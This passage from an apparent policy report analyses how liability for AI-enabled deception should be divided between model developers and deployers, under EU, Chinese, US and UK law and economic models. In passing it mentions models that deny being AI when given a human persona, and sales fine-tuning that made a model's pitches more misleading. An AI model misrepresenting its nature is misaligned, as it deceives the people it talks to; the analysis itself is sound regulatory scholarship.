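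The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so penalizing a deployer for inventing forty mattress buyers raises no great constitutional difficulty. Restricting the tool is harder to justify. Ferguson warned in his Rytr dissent that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because somebody might type a fake review in it. Consumer Reports replied that nobody has a right to engage in deceptive practices, and that the FTC had acted against the tool's most obvious use rather than a merely possible one. That reply works only if deception was the tool's main use, and the 2024 complaint lacked evidence that it was. The 2024 order also burdened speech much less than a ban on a word processor would, because it banned one advertised function and left Rytr's other 42 tools on sale.

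The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Character Technologies had compared its characters to those in video games and films, which the First Amendment protects. The judge wanted to know why words strung together by a model are expressive in the same way. The parties settled before the court resolved the question.

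## Laws that assign duties to developers and deployers

The FTC judged Rytr's review generator under a doctrine that grew out of a case about falsely labelled clothing. Newer laws specify which kinds of company they bind. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, assigns some duties to providers of AI systems and others to deployers.

### How the AI Act divides disclosure

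A provider must design any system that talks to people so that they learn they are dealing with AI. If the system generates text, images, sound or video, the provider must also mark the output in machine-readable form and provide a way to detect it. A deployer must tell the public about deepfakes and some kinds of published text. The European Commission explained these duties in its guidelines of July 2026, which do not bind the courts.

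Article 50 applies to AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot with its interface, and does not explicitly cover the models inside them. The garden-tool shop built its chatbot on a rented model, so it is the chatbot's provider and must make sure customers know that Emma is an AI. The company that trained the model has no such duty to those customers, though the European Commission encourages model developers to build disclosure into their models. The Commission adds that for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, such measures may be part of the safety work the Act already requires.

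The Chinese dating studio trained no model, but if it had sought users in the EU, it would have been the provider of its apps, and Anthropic would have had no Article 50 duty to those users. This division of duties fits what each company knew. But it also requires the business that planned the deception to disclose it, so the rule depends on fines to work against a dishonest provider.

An honest business will find the European Commission's guidelines demanding. The Commission wants a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Given the results of Gausen and colleagues, a shop that names its bot Emma and relies on how the model behaves by default would probably break this rule. On the telephone, the system must say at the start that it is AI, and a special tone is not enough. One notice will usually do, but companion apps and complaints lines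 are likely to need reminders. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Luna, the AI shop manager, would have had to do this when it phoned job applicants.

The marking duty could help with fake reviews, because a review site that found a mark would know that a model had written the text. But the Act does not require the site to check for marks. The European Commission does not count a platform as a deployer if it only passes on other people's content, but "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The marking duty excludes standard editing help, such as correcting the language of a genuine complaint.

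### An article by an author who does not exist

The deployer's duty covers AI text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts text that has had human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The first uncertainty about the guide signed by Laura Brandt is whether air purifiers are a matter of public interest. The European Commission excludes product descriptions and advertisements from this category unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. A guide that promises relief from asthma is therefore probably covered, but AdVon's guide to volleyballs probably would not be. Space Daily's science news would be covered.

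The review must examine the substance of the text and at least include fact-checking. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system edit the work does not count. AdVon's practice of regenerating a passage until it made sense would surely not qualify. If a model changes the substance of the text after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

The publisher can hold editorial responsibility in Laura Brandt's place, but her invented experience is a bigger obstacle to publishing the guide without a label. "I have tested appliances for twenty years" is a factual claim, and an editor who properly checked the guide would have to delete it. Without such claims, the publisher could still release a properly checked guide under her name and leave it unlabelled.

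The author's portrait may need a label even if the article does not. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing persons" and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and mentions realistic AI personas. On that reading, the generated headshot of Drew Ortiz would be a deepfake. But none of the Commission's examples involves a byline, and a court could decide that "existing persons" excludes invented people.

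A magazine is the deployer if it directs its contractors' use of AI, but probably not if it only publishes a vendor's AI-made text and portrait. Under this law, Arena and AdVon would therefore have had the same argument they had in public about who had decided what.

Even with a perfect label, readers would learn only that AI was involved. European readers depend on older consumer law to learn that Laura Brandt is imaginary. The European Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make a misleading advertisement lawful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

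### Start dates and fines

EU legislators delayed only one of these duties, the marking duty. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. That period has ended. The regulation's much longer delays apply to high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that companies do not have to label content generated before August. But they must label an older AI-written text on a matter of public interest if they publish it after that date. The new rule therefore does not cover the articles that Sports Illustrated and Space Daily ran under invented names before August.

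Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses the limit is the lower of the two, so a content vendor with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, which might be less than it earns from the articles.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office supervises a system only if the same corporate group made both the system and its model, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. So it would supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, but not a shop's bot built on an OpenAI model. Anyone can complain to the national authorities, including a reader who has lost no money. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish its decision and name the company, according to EUR-Lex. Developers do not have to do either when they ban a customer, and Anthropic did not name the dating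 studio.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A business can move between the roles of developer and deployer without noticing. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) lists six ways this can happen. The most common one in this report's cases is building a product on someone else's model, as the garden-tool shop did. Such a business does not take on the model developer's heavier documentation and safety duties.

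A business can also take on some of the developer's duties by altering the model itself. The AI Office proposed to presume that a business has done so if the alteration used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Hacker and Holweg consider this threshold useful but insufficient, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They would also ask whether the change creates or increases a risk. The sales training in El and Zou's experiment was tiny compared with the original training, so it would fall below the threshold, but it might meet the risk test because it made one model's pitches more misleading.

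Writing a system prompt does not alter the model, so an operator who buys a finished chatbot and tells it never to admit to being an AI may still be only a deployer. Article 50 does not require deployers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. The vendor might be held responsible for selling a chatbot that lets customers switch off disclosure, but the guidelines do not clearly settle this. Consumer law would be the more reliable basis for a case against the operator.

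How a company uses a model can also change its role under the Act. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. An employer in the EU that let an agent like Luna interview applicants could be in the same position, though the main duties for such systems now don't start until December 2027.

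### Duties to state a usage policy and to enforce it

The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models which usage policies apply. *Annex XI*, as copied on the website of the compliance firm Prighter, also requires developers to include the policies in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

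Klyman found in 2024 that the AI Act does not require developers to enforce their usage policies or to include particular prohibitions in them. A developer could give every customer a policy that forbids fake reviews, never check any accounts, and still satisfy the Act's annexes. The policy still has some value, because an app builder that has received it can't later claim it wasn't told, and a regulator could use it as evidence of what misuse the developer considered foreseeable.

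China's interim measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, go further by requiring providers to act against users who employ their services for illegal activities. According to the text Klyman quotes, providers can warn users, limit functions, or suspend or end the service. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to use much the same sanctions, but in China providers have a duty to the state to use them.

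The Chinese duty concerns illegal use, so it misses some conduct that a typical usage policy forbids. For example, a chatbot that lets customers assume it is human might break Anthropic's policy without breaking any law. But the duty also covers far more than such a policy in other areas. Klyman also cites official guidance of February 2024 that lists 31 risks, among them "false and harmful information" and subverting state power. A developer that must police all of these has a reason to read customers' conversations closely and to cut off political speech along with fraud. A democracy could copy the duty to act against fraudsters without copying the list, but it would still have to decide how much monitoring it wanted.

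### What the Product Liability Directive compensates

People deceived by a business do not receive the fines imposed under the AI Act, but some can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective software. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

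According to Hacker and Holweg, the Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the destruction or corruption of their data. A customer who pays €900 for a bad mattress because of forty invented reviews has only lost money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and under the Directive's recitals it does not by itself give rise to liability. The same applies to the man who spent his savings on coins to talk to Maya, unless the deception caused him a medically recognised psychological injury.

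A few deceptions could cause harm that the Directive covers. If advice like that in AdVon's microwave reviews caused a kitchen fire in Europe, the property damage would be a covered type of harm. The claimant would still have to identify a defective product, and the Directive treats software as a product but not the content of a digital file, such as an article. She would have to argue that the writing tool or its model was defective, which is hard if it was sold for drafting and an editor was supposed to check the draft.

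The Directive also divides liability along the supply chain. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then offers it on the market counts as a new manufacturer, but is not liable if the defect lies in a part they did not change. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model and running the same tests on both versions to find where a fault came from. If the unmodified model already claims to be human when given a plain persona, the developer helped cause the fault. If it does so only after the customer's training, the customer probably caused it.

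Victims have to claim for financial loss under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims but withdrew it. In Germany, the Netherlands and Austria, a person can sometimes claim damages from a company that broke a statute meant to protect individuals. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. If courts agree, a user misled by an unlabelled dating bot could sue the app's maker, as the bot's provider, for breaking Article 50. It would be harder to sue the model's developer, which had no duty under Article 50.

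### American state laws

State legislatures have mostly put disclosure duties on the business that deals with the customer. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot avoids liability. The dating studio's conduct closely matches what the law prohibits. Cursor's support bot "Sam" probably does not violate it, because the statute requires intent to deceive and Cursor wasn't trying to sell anything in those emails. The law binds whoever uses the bot, so supplying the model is not by itself a violation.

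Unlike California's law, Maine's 2025 law does not require intent. It prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly says otherwise. A shop that gives its chatbot a staff photograph and doesn't say it is a bot could break Maine's law without breaking California's.

Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks whether she is talking to a person. Members of regulated occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. The on-request rule doesn't help customers who never suspect a bot, but it does forbid the worst lie, which is claiming to be human when asked, and a regulator can test compliance by asking.

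California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires the operator to say that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. The law excludes bots used only for customer service. Users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That minimum matters when each victim has lost only a few dollars.

Another California statute of 2025, AB 316, does bind developers. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument Air Canada made to the Canadian tribunal, that a chatbot is responsible for itself. The statute does not make anybody liable. The claimant still needs a legal basis for the suit, such as fraud or negligence, and a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the deception or that the deployer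 caused the loss.

In early 2026 New York legislators introduced the FAIR News Act, which would require news organisations to label content substantially written by generative AI and have a person review it before publication. As introduced, the bill would bind news organisations, not model developers. It would require both the label and the review, whereas under the EU rule human review can remove the need for a label.

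### Federal proposals

Two kinds of federal proposal would change this division. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Like the product claims in *Garcia*, the bill would suit cases about harmful companion apps better than cases about fake reviews, where the natural defendant would be the business that misused the tool.

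The other proposals would override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a legislative proposal to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so pre-emption would have to come from Congress or from a court that found a conflict with existing federal law. Depending on its wording, a federal statute could displace California's bot law but leave the state's general fraud laws in place.

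### The British ban on fake reviews

Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting or commissioning a review that is presented as based on a genuine experience but is not. The ban applies whatever technology was used to write the review, and authorities do not have to show that the review changed anyone's decision.

Anyone who publishes consumer reviews, including platforms, must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fake ones from appearing and to remove any that do. The duty therefore falls on the company that holds the purchase records and account histories. The American rule on fake reviews imposes no comparable general duty on sites that merely host reviews.

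The Act also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews. This clearly covers a broker who sells forty reviews for a fixed price. A tool like Rytr's would be a harder case, because the seller could say that it offered help with drafting. The ban is even less likely to cover a general model, unless the developer markets it for producing fake reviews. But the clause could apply to a supplier between the model developer and the trader without raising the American argument over means and instrumentalities.

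The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. In 2025, Google and Amazon promised the CMA they would do more against fake reviews, but those cases began under older law.

The table gives the EU rules as of December 2026, the American and British rules as of the start of 2026, and the Chinese measures as adopted in 2023. "Developer" here means the company that trained the model. There may have been cases even where the last column lists only an enforcer.

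| Law | Duty on the developer | Duty on the deployer | Penalty | Enforcer and known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None for the model alone; disclosure and marking if it also provides the system | Label deepfakes and some published text; disclosure and marking if it built the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems |
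| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | State the usage policy; no duty to enforce it | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | AI Office |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate for injury, property damage and data loss from a defective product | The same, if it substantially modified the product | Damages | National courts, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Act against users who break the law | The same, if it offers the service to the public | Warnings, correction orders, suspension | Chinese regulators |
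| California bot law | None for supplying a model | Do not use a bot deceptively to sell or to sway votes | Up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law | State attorney general |
| California AB 316 | May not blame the AI's autonomy | May not blame the AI's autonomy | None; it removes a defence | Courts, in private suits |
| California companion chatbot law | None, unless it runs the companion | Say that the companion is artificial | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Courts, in private suits |
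| Maine chatbot law | None for supplying a model | Do not let a chatbot pass as human in trade | Remedies under the state's unfair trade practices law | State attorney general |
| Utah AI disclosure law | None for supplying a model | Disclose when a customer asks | Up to $2,500 per violation | State consumer protection division |
| UK fake-review ban | Do not offer traders services that facilitate fakes | Do not submit or commission fakes; platforms must prevent and remove them | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | CMA; promises from Google and Amazon in 2025, under older law |

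## Theoretical arguments for dividing liability

Economists who study accident law usually start from the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Once liable, that party will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, so regulators don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI and warns that when several companies could each reduce a harm, exempting one leaves it with too little reason to spend money on prevention.

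### Cheapest prevention when the deception is intended

The mattress shop can prevent its forty fake reviews by not ordering them. It would lose the profit from the deception, but society would lose little, because that money came from misled buyers and honest competitors. The developer would have to build a detector, pay people to check its results and turn away some honest customers by mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbots, most of the businesses the detector flagged were honest. So for intended deception, the principle usually favors placing liability on the deployer.

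An argument from cost can assign responsibility to the developer when a model does something nobody ordered. If a model with a plain human persona tends to deny being an AI, the developer can correct this once for every customer, which is cheaper than having thousands of shops correct it separately. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides responsibility similarly, but on the moral ground that responsibility follows intent. The developer is responsible for the system's basic dispositions and known failures, and the deployer for the choice of application, the safeguard settings and any misleading promises. On either argument, a shop that orders its model to claim to be human is responsible for the lie, while the developer bears more responsibility if the model makes the claim unprompted.

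### A model of honest users and unreliable AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare liability for developers with liability for users. The user, who might be a doctor or an engineer, chooses between a risky option and a safe one that earns nothing and harms nobody. The risky option earns a gain, but in bad circumstances it does other people harm greater than that gain.

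Before choosing, the user can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With a probability called the system's reliability, the recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, which is right half the time. Overall:

chance that the recommendation is right = (1 + reliability) ÷ 2

The developer can pay to make the model more reliable, but customers can't see how much the developer has spent. The user can also pay to double-check a recommendation, which exposes some of the baseless ones.

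Suppose the gain is 1, the harm is 3, bad circumstances have a prior chance of 0.5, and the reliability is 0.2. The recommendation is right 60% of the time. Because good and bad circumstances were equally likely to begin with, a favourable recommendation still leaves a 0.4 chance of harm. The expected value to society of going ahead is:

1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2

A user who is liable for the harm bears that loss and so declines, while a user who can shift the liability to the developer and has no reputation at stake proceeds, because they keep the gain of 1 whatever happens. With these numbers, a liable user follows an unchecked recommendation only if the reliability is above one third.

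Checking can make even this poor system useful. Suppose a check costs 0.05 and exposes 80% of baseless recommendations. Out of 100 favourable recommendations, the user would then drop 64 and act on 36, of which 28 would turn out well and 8 would do harm. Net of the checks, each favourable recommendation is worth 0.07 on average, so a liable user has a reason to check. A user who can shift liability saves the 0.05 and acts on the recommendations without checking them.

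The argument against making users liable is that the developer then has no reason to improve the system, because customers can't see its spending on reliability and so won't pay more for a more reliable system. If the developer were liable, it would save 0.075 in expected damages per recommendation for every ten percentage points of added reliability, assuming that users don't check the recommendations.

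A liable developer would also hesitate to sell a system this unreliable. Half of its recommendations are favourable, and each favourable one is worth 1 to a user who faces no liability, so that user would pay at most 0.5 per recommendation. The developer, however, would expect to pay 0.6 in damages for each one. It would have to raise the reliability above one third or charge so much that nobody bought. The reckless user might therefore never get the recommendation.

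De Chiara and colleagues compare developer liability and user liability by the combined profits of developer and user, which also measure the benefit to society because whoever is liable pays for the harm in full. User liability can do better only if checking is worth its cost and the technology starts out moderately reliable. Once checking matters less, developer liability is better because it still rewards improvement. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile at a reliability of 87.5%, and developer liability would overtake user liability somewhere below that point. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

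When the developer is liable, better checking by users can lead it to spend less than is efficient, because the checking prevents some of the harm the developer would have had to pay for. If customers could observe the system's accuracy, making users liable would produce the best outcome on both sides, since customers would pay for a better system. Public testing of accuracy could therefore partly replace developer liability.

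### When the user wants the false output

The user in this model doesn't know whether harm will follow and would rather avoid it. That describes the garden-tool shop, whose chatbot gets the warranty wrong, but not the mattress shop, which knows before it writes a prompt that its reviewers do not exist. Several of the model's results change for a user like the mattress shop.

User liability still deters, for a simpler reason. A shop that expects to pay 3 for a deception that earns it 1 will not go ahead, whatever the AI recommends. Supervision, however, loses its value because the shop already knows about the deception. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which users escape liability if they check the output, and the developer pays instead. This rewards honest users for taking care, though it can lead them to check too much. But a dishonest shop would willingly check its fake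 reviews to make sure they were convincing, and could then leave the developer to pay for the harm.

When a business uses a model to deceive people, making the model more reliable only makes the deception more convincing. The useful investments are in making the model refuse such work and in detecting dishonest customers. But outsiders can't see how much a developer spends on detection, honest customers gain little from it directly, and dishonest customers would prefer less of it. The market therefore gives developers little reward for this spending, which is a reason to give them some liability even for deceptions they did not intend.

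Developer liability for intended deception becomes more attractive as developers get better at telling deceivers from honest customers. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help them do that, so the result about timing does not carry over to intended deception. Reputation also deters some businesses more than others, because a well-known newspaper has a lot to lose from a scandal, while an anonymous studio can rename its apps.

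The original model better fits a shop that names its bot Emma and gives it no instruction about lying. The shop can easily check, so there is a good case for making it liable if it doesn't.

### When the customer cannot pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked whether a manufacturer should pay when a customer uses its product to injure someone else. Their main example is guns, and they say the framework also covers intentional harm, including crime. If customers can pay for the harm they do, liability for customers alone is best. Customers then take care, demand safe products, and buy no more than they should, because the price and their expected damages together reflect the product's full cost to society.

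Customers who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care and buy too much. In the basic version of the economic model, the best rule makes the customer pay first, up to the limit of their assets, and the manufacturer pay the shortfall. Applied to AI, this rule would leave a solvent mattress shop fully liable, and the developer would pay only if the shop's money ran out.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes or is out of the courts' reach. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so liability deters them too little. Liability has a similarly weak effect on a company that can pay but is hard to find. If it expects victims to identify it only one time in ten, it will count only a tenth of the damages.

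The dating-app network is an example of an offshore deployer, but the sums here are invented. Suppose a studio would earn $400,000 from false profiles that cost its users $1 million. Screening would cost the developer $200,000 for every such studio among its customers and would stop 60% of these studios. The table shows how the incentives change with the amount a court could collect, assuming that victims sue whenever they lose money and that the developer has to cover any shortfall.

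| Assets a court can reach | Studio's result if it goes ahead | Shortfall for the developer | Average saving from screening, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Loses $600,000, so it stays out | None | None |
| $100,000 | Gains $300,000 | $900,000 | $540,000 |
| None, because it is offshore | Gains $400,000 | $1 million | $600,000 |

Without liability, the developer would save nothing by screening in any of these cases, so it would probably not spend the $200,000. If it had to cover the shortfall, it would screen in the last two. But victims could use this rule only if they knew which developer's model wrote the messages, and an app owner who hides their identity is unlikely to name the model's supplier.

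Honest customers would bear part of the cost. In the $100,000 case, screening and the remaining damages come to $560,000 per studio, which adds $56 to each bill when spread over 10,000 honest customers. Higher prices can also drive honest customers away. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make, and 99% of customers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. A manufacturer that has to cover the harm must charge $13, one cent more than the product is worth to the harmless customers. They stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful customers remain. Likewise, AI access could easily be worth more to a fake-review seller than to a bakery that uses it for a newsletter.

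A gun maker usually cannot control what happens after the sale, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see some misuse and close the account. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies companies with this kind of control, in this case online platforms that connect businesses with users. The platform can raise its price to drive harmful businesses away, or audit businesses and block the harmful ones it finds.

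A platform can screen out harmful businesses by raising its price only if they leave before honest ones do. Suppose an honest business gains 3 from each contact with a user and has a 10% chance of doing harm worth 10, while a harmful one gains 4 and has an 80% chance of doing the same harm. If neither pays damages, the harmful business can outbid the honest one, so the platform has to audit. But if courts can collect more than about 1.4 of the 10 from whichever business did the harm, the harmful business expects to gain less than the honest one, and a price increase drives it out first. Recovering even a small part of the damages from deployers could therefore make a large difference.

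If courts can collect nothing from the businesses, the best liability for the platform in this example is 8.75 under Hua and Spier's formula, below the full harm of 10. Full liability would make the platform audit too much, because it ignores the profits of the businesses it blocks. That is a weak reason for leniency towards a platform that serves fraudsters, since few people would count a fraudster's profit as a benefit to society. A better reason is that a platform may block honest businesses by mistake, which the basic model assumes never happens.

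Hua and Spier also find that platform liability is less useful when users understand the risk and can refuse to deal with a business. A reader of an article by Laura Brandt can't protect herself this way, because she doesn't know there is anything to refuse. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more cautious, finding that mandatory platform liability is less likely to help consumers when sellers cannot pay damages. The gains increase, however, if the platform invests in screening sellers. For AI developers, the benefits of liability therefore depend largely on whether screening works.

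### Objections to developer liability

A developer that pays for every deception it misses, but nothing for rejecting honest customers, will reject too many of them. A novelist can't claim damages when the model refuses to write a fictional testimonial, and the developer has little reason to avoid losing her business because it earns only a few cents from a typical text. Courts could reduce this problem by holding the developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. As Shavell points out, a party that takes proper care under such a rule escapes liability entirely, so the incentive to take care is stronger and works even for some companies with limited assets. A developer that had met the standard would gain nothing by refusing more customers. However, courts would have to decide how many wrongful refusals reasonable care allows.

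Liability could also push developers to monitor their customers. To discover that the second Maya is a fraud, the developer would have to read her conversations with lonely people and compare them with the app's advertising. Customers who now keep their content out of the developer's logs might lose that option. Less intrusive checks, such as asking new customers what they are building, would do little against an established publisher. But such a publisher can usually pay damages itself, so developer liability matters least in that case.

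The objection about open models is harder to answer. A fake-review business that loses its account can download a model and carry on. In the offshore studio example, screening prevents an average of $600,000 of harm per studio if the studios it stops give up. If two thirds of them switch to open models instead, it prevents only $200,000, which is what it costs. If more switch, screening costs more than the harm it prevents. A liable developer would screen anyway, because it would not be liable for the harm those studios do with other models.

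How many would switch probably depends on the kind of deception. A small open model can easily write short product reviews. The dating studio went to the trouble of reaching Claude through resellers, which suggests that it preferred a hosted model to a free one. Better open models would weaken that preference.

Small developers would find screening and lawsuits harder to afford than OpenAI or Google would. Dishonest customers would move to small developers if the law exempted them, even though an exemption seems fair. Putting liability only on established firms does not reliably help newcomers either. Zennyo finds that such rules may deter new platforms from entering the market. A standard of reasonable care could instead vary with the number of customers and the warning signs. A small company with little suspicious traffic would then have little to do.

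*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to shield participating developers from tort claims (private suits for compensation) over their users' misuse. Statutory duties such as consumer protection would still apply, but developers would lose the incentive to act on a warning that no statute covers. As an alternative, the paper suggests presuming that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. This would keep the incentive, but victims would struggle to prove their case because most of the evidence they need is in the developer's logs.

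### Objections to leaving liability with the deployer alone

Deployer-only liability fails if nobody can find the deployer or the deployer cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat these as separate problems, although earlier writers often used the same terms for both. The two problems need different remedies, because identity checks can reveal a hidden company but don't help if it cannot pay.

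Shavell lists several remedies for the lack of money, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Insurance suits the garden-tool shop's errors better than the mattress shop's lies, since courts may refuse on public policy grounds to enforce insurance that covers such wrongdoing. A minimum asset requirement would keep out some fraudsters, but also honest start-ups. Shavell (2005) acknowledges in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can exclude people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. Criminal penalties can deter someone with no money if the police can reach them.

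Shavell's list also includes liability for another party that has assets and can control the wrongdoer. Defenders of developers can reply that this party could instead be an app store, an advertising company, a review site or a payment company. For the dating apps, Apple and Google may well have been able to act more cheaply than Anthropic. An offshore deployer is a good reason to make some other company liable, but the choice of company still has to depend on which one could prevent the harm most cheaply.

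The other objection is that a developer can profit by ignoring warnings. Suppose a victim sends the developer a convincing complaint about an account that pays $2,000 a year, and an investigation would cost $5,000. If the developer is never liable, ignoring the complaint saves the $5,000 and keeps the $2,000 a year. The savings on investigations may tempt it more than the fees, since deceptive text is so cheap to produce that the fees are small.

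Developers have other reasons to respond, including their reputation and their own policies, and they have closed accounts without a court order. But OpenAI suspended Delphi and FoloToy only after public criticism, so unpublicized complaints may well receive less attention. The knowledge test in the Rytr order already leaves room for a claim against a supplier that knows of the deception and carries on, and a clear rule would make that supplier's risk of liability more definite.

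### Four ways to divide liability

Under role-based duties, each company has to do what its position allows. BSA compares this to privacy law, which separates companies that decide why to process personal data from companies that process it for them. The approach is practical for honest companies but, like the AI Act's disclosure rule, it gives important duties to the business that planned the deception. For example, BSA describes the deployer as best placed to receive users' complaints, but the dating studio used what it knew of its users' suspicions to keep deceiving them.

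The EU's AI Act has a related weakness. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), its duties for deployers address misuse only indirectly and in narrowly defined forms. They mostly cover how to use a system properly, which doesn't help much if the deployer is the one misusing it.

Liability after notice would make the developer pay for harm that occurs after it has received good evidence of a particular deception and failed to act. The developer would not have to monitor all its customers, but it would be liable if it ignored a well-supported complaint. Earlier victims would have no claim against the developer under this rule, and competitors could send false complaints to get an honest business cut off. The developer would need time to investigate, and the customer would need a chance to respond.

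The developer's own software can also flag risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its own tool had flagged. For intended deception this seems too strict, because many flags may be wrong. It would be more sensible to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and to hold the developer liable if it ignored flags that an inquiry would have confirmed. The paper would often release a developer from liability if a user deliberately got around reasonable safeguards.

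Know-your-customer checks would require developers and resellers to establish who is buying access and for what purpose. The checks would make deployer liability more effective, since victims and regulators would know whom to pursue, and they would reveal less about honest customers than reading their conversations does. A fraudster can still use a shell company or someone else's identity. A law could enforce the checks by making developers and resellers that skip them pay the victims.

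Joint liability would let victims claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could recover the other's share. Suppose a court assigns 90% of the fault for $1 million of harm to the deployer and 10% to the developer, and the deployer has only $100,000. If each company owes only its own share, the victims get $200,000. Under joint liability, they can get the full $1 million from the developer. The developer can then recover only $100,000 of the $900,000 the deployer owes it, so its net payment is $900,000, nine times its share.

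The table shows who would pay the victims in three situations. In the third row, the assumption is that a developer pays if it skipped the checks. In the last row, the assumption is that victims do not have to prove the developer was at fault.

| Rule | Mattress shop with enough money | Offshore studio that nobody has reported | Offshore studio after the developer ignores a sound complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
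| Role-based duties | The shop | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, though a regulator might fine the developer |
| Liability after notice | The shop | Probably nobody | The developer, for harm after the complaint |
| Know-your-customer checks | The shop | The developer, if it skipped the checks | The developer, if it skipped the checks |
| Joint liability | The shop, or the developer with a right to recover the money | The developer | The developer |

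A legislature could also combine these rules by requiring identity checks, keeping deployers primarily liable, and applying joint liability only to developers that skipped the checks or ignored a sound complaint. That would spare a careful developer the $900,000 bill, but victims of an offshore studio would get nothing if the developer had run the checks and acted on sound complaints. Paying those victims would require a compensation fund or strict liability for the developer, and honest customers would probably bear much of the cost through higher prices.

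Any rule that divides damages by fault depends on how juries and judges assign fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors divide blame among a victim, a deployer, a user and the AI system, and where the system's share goes when they can't blame it. In one illustration, the system has 15% of the blame and the deployer 40%, so the deployer would have 55% if it took on the system's whole share. In practice, some of that share can go to the user or the victim instead. Any part that goes to the victim reduces the victim's compensation, even though the developer and deployer are no less responsible.
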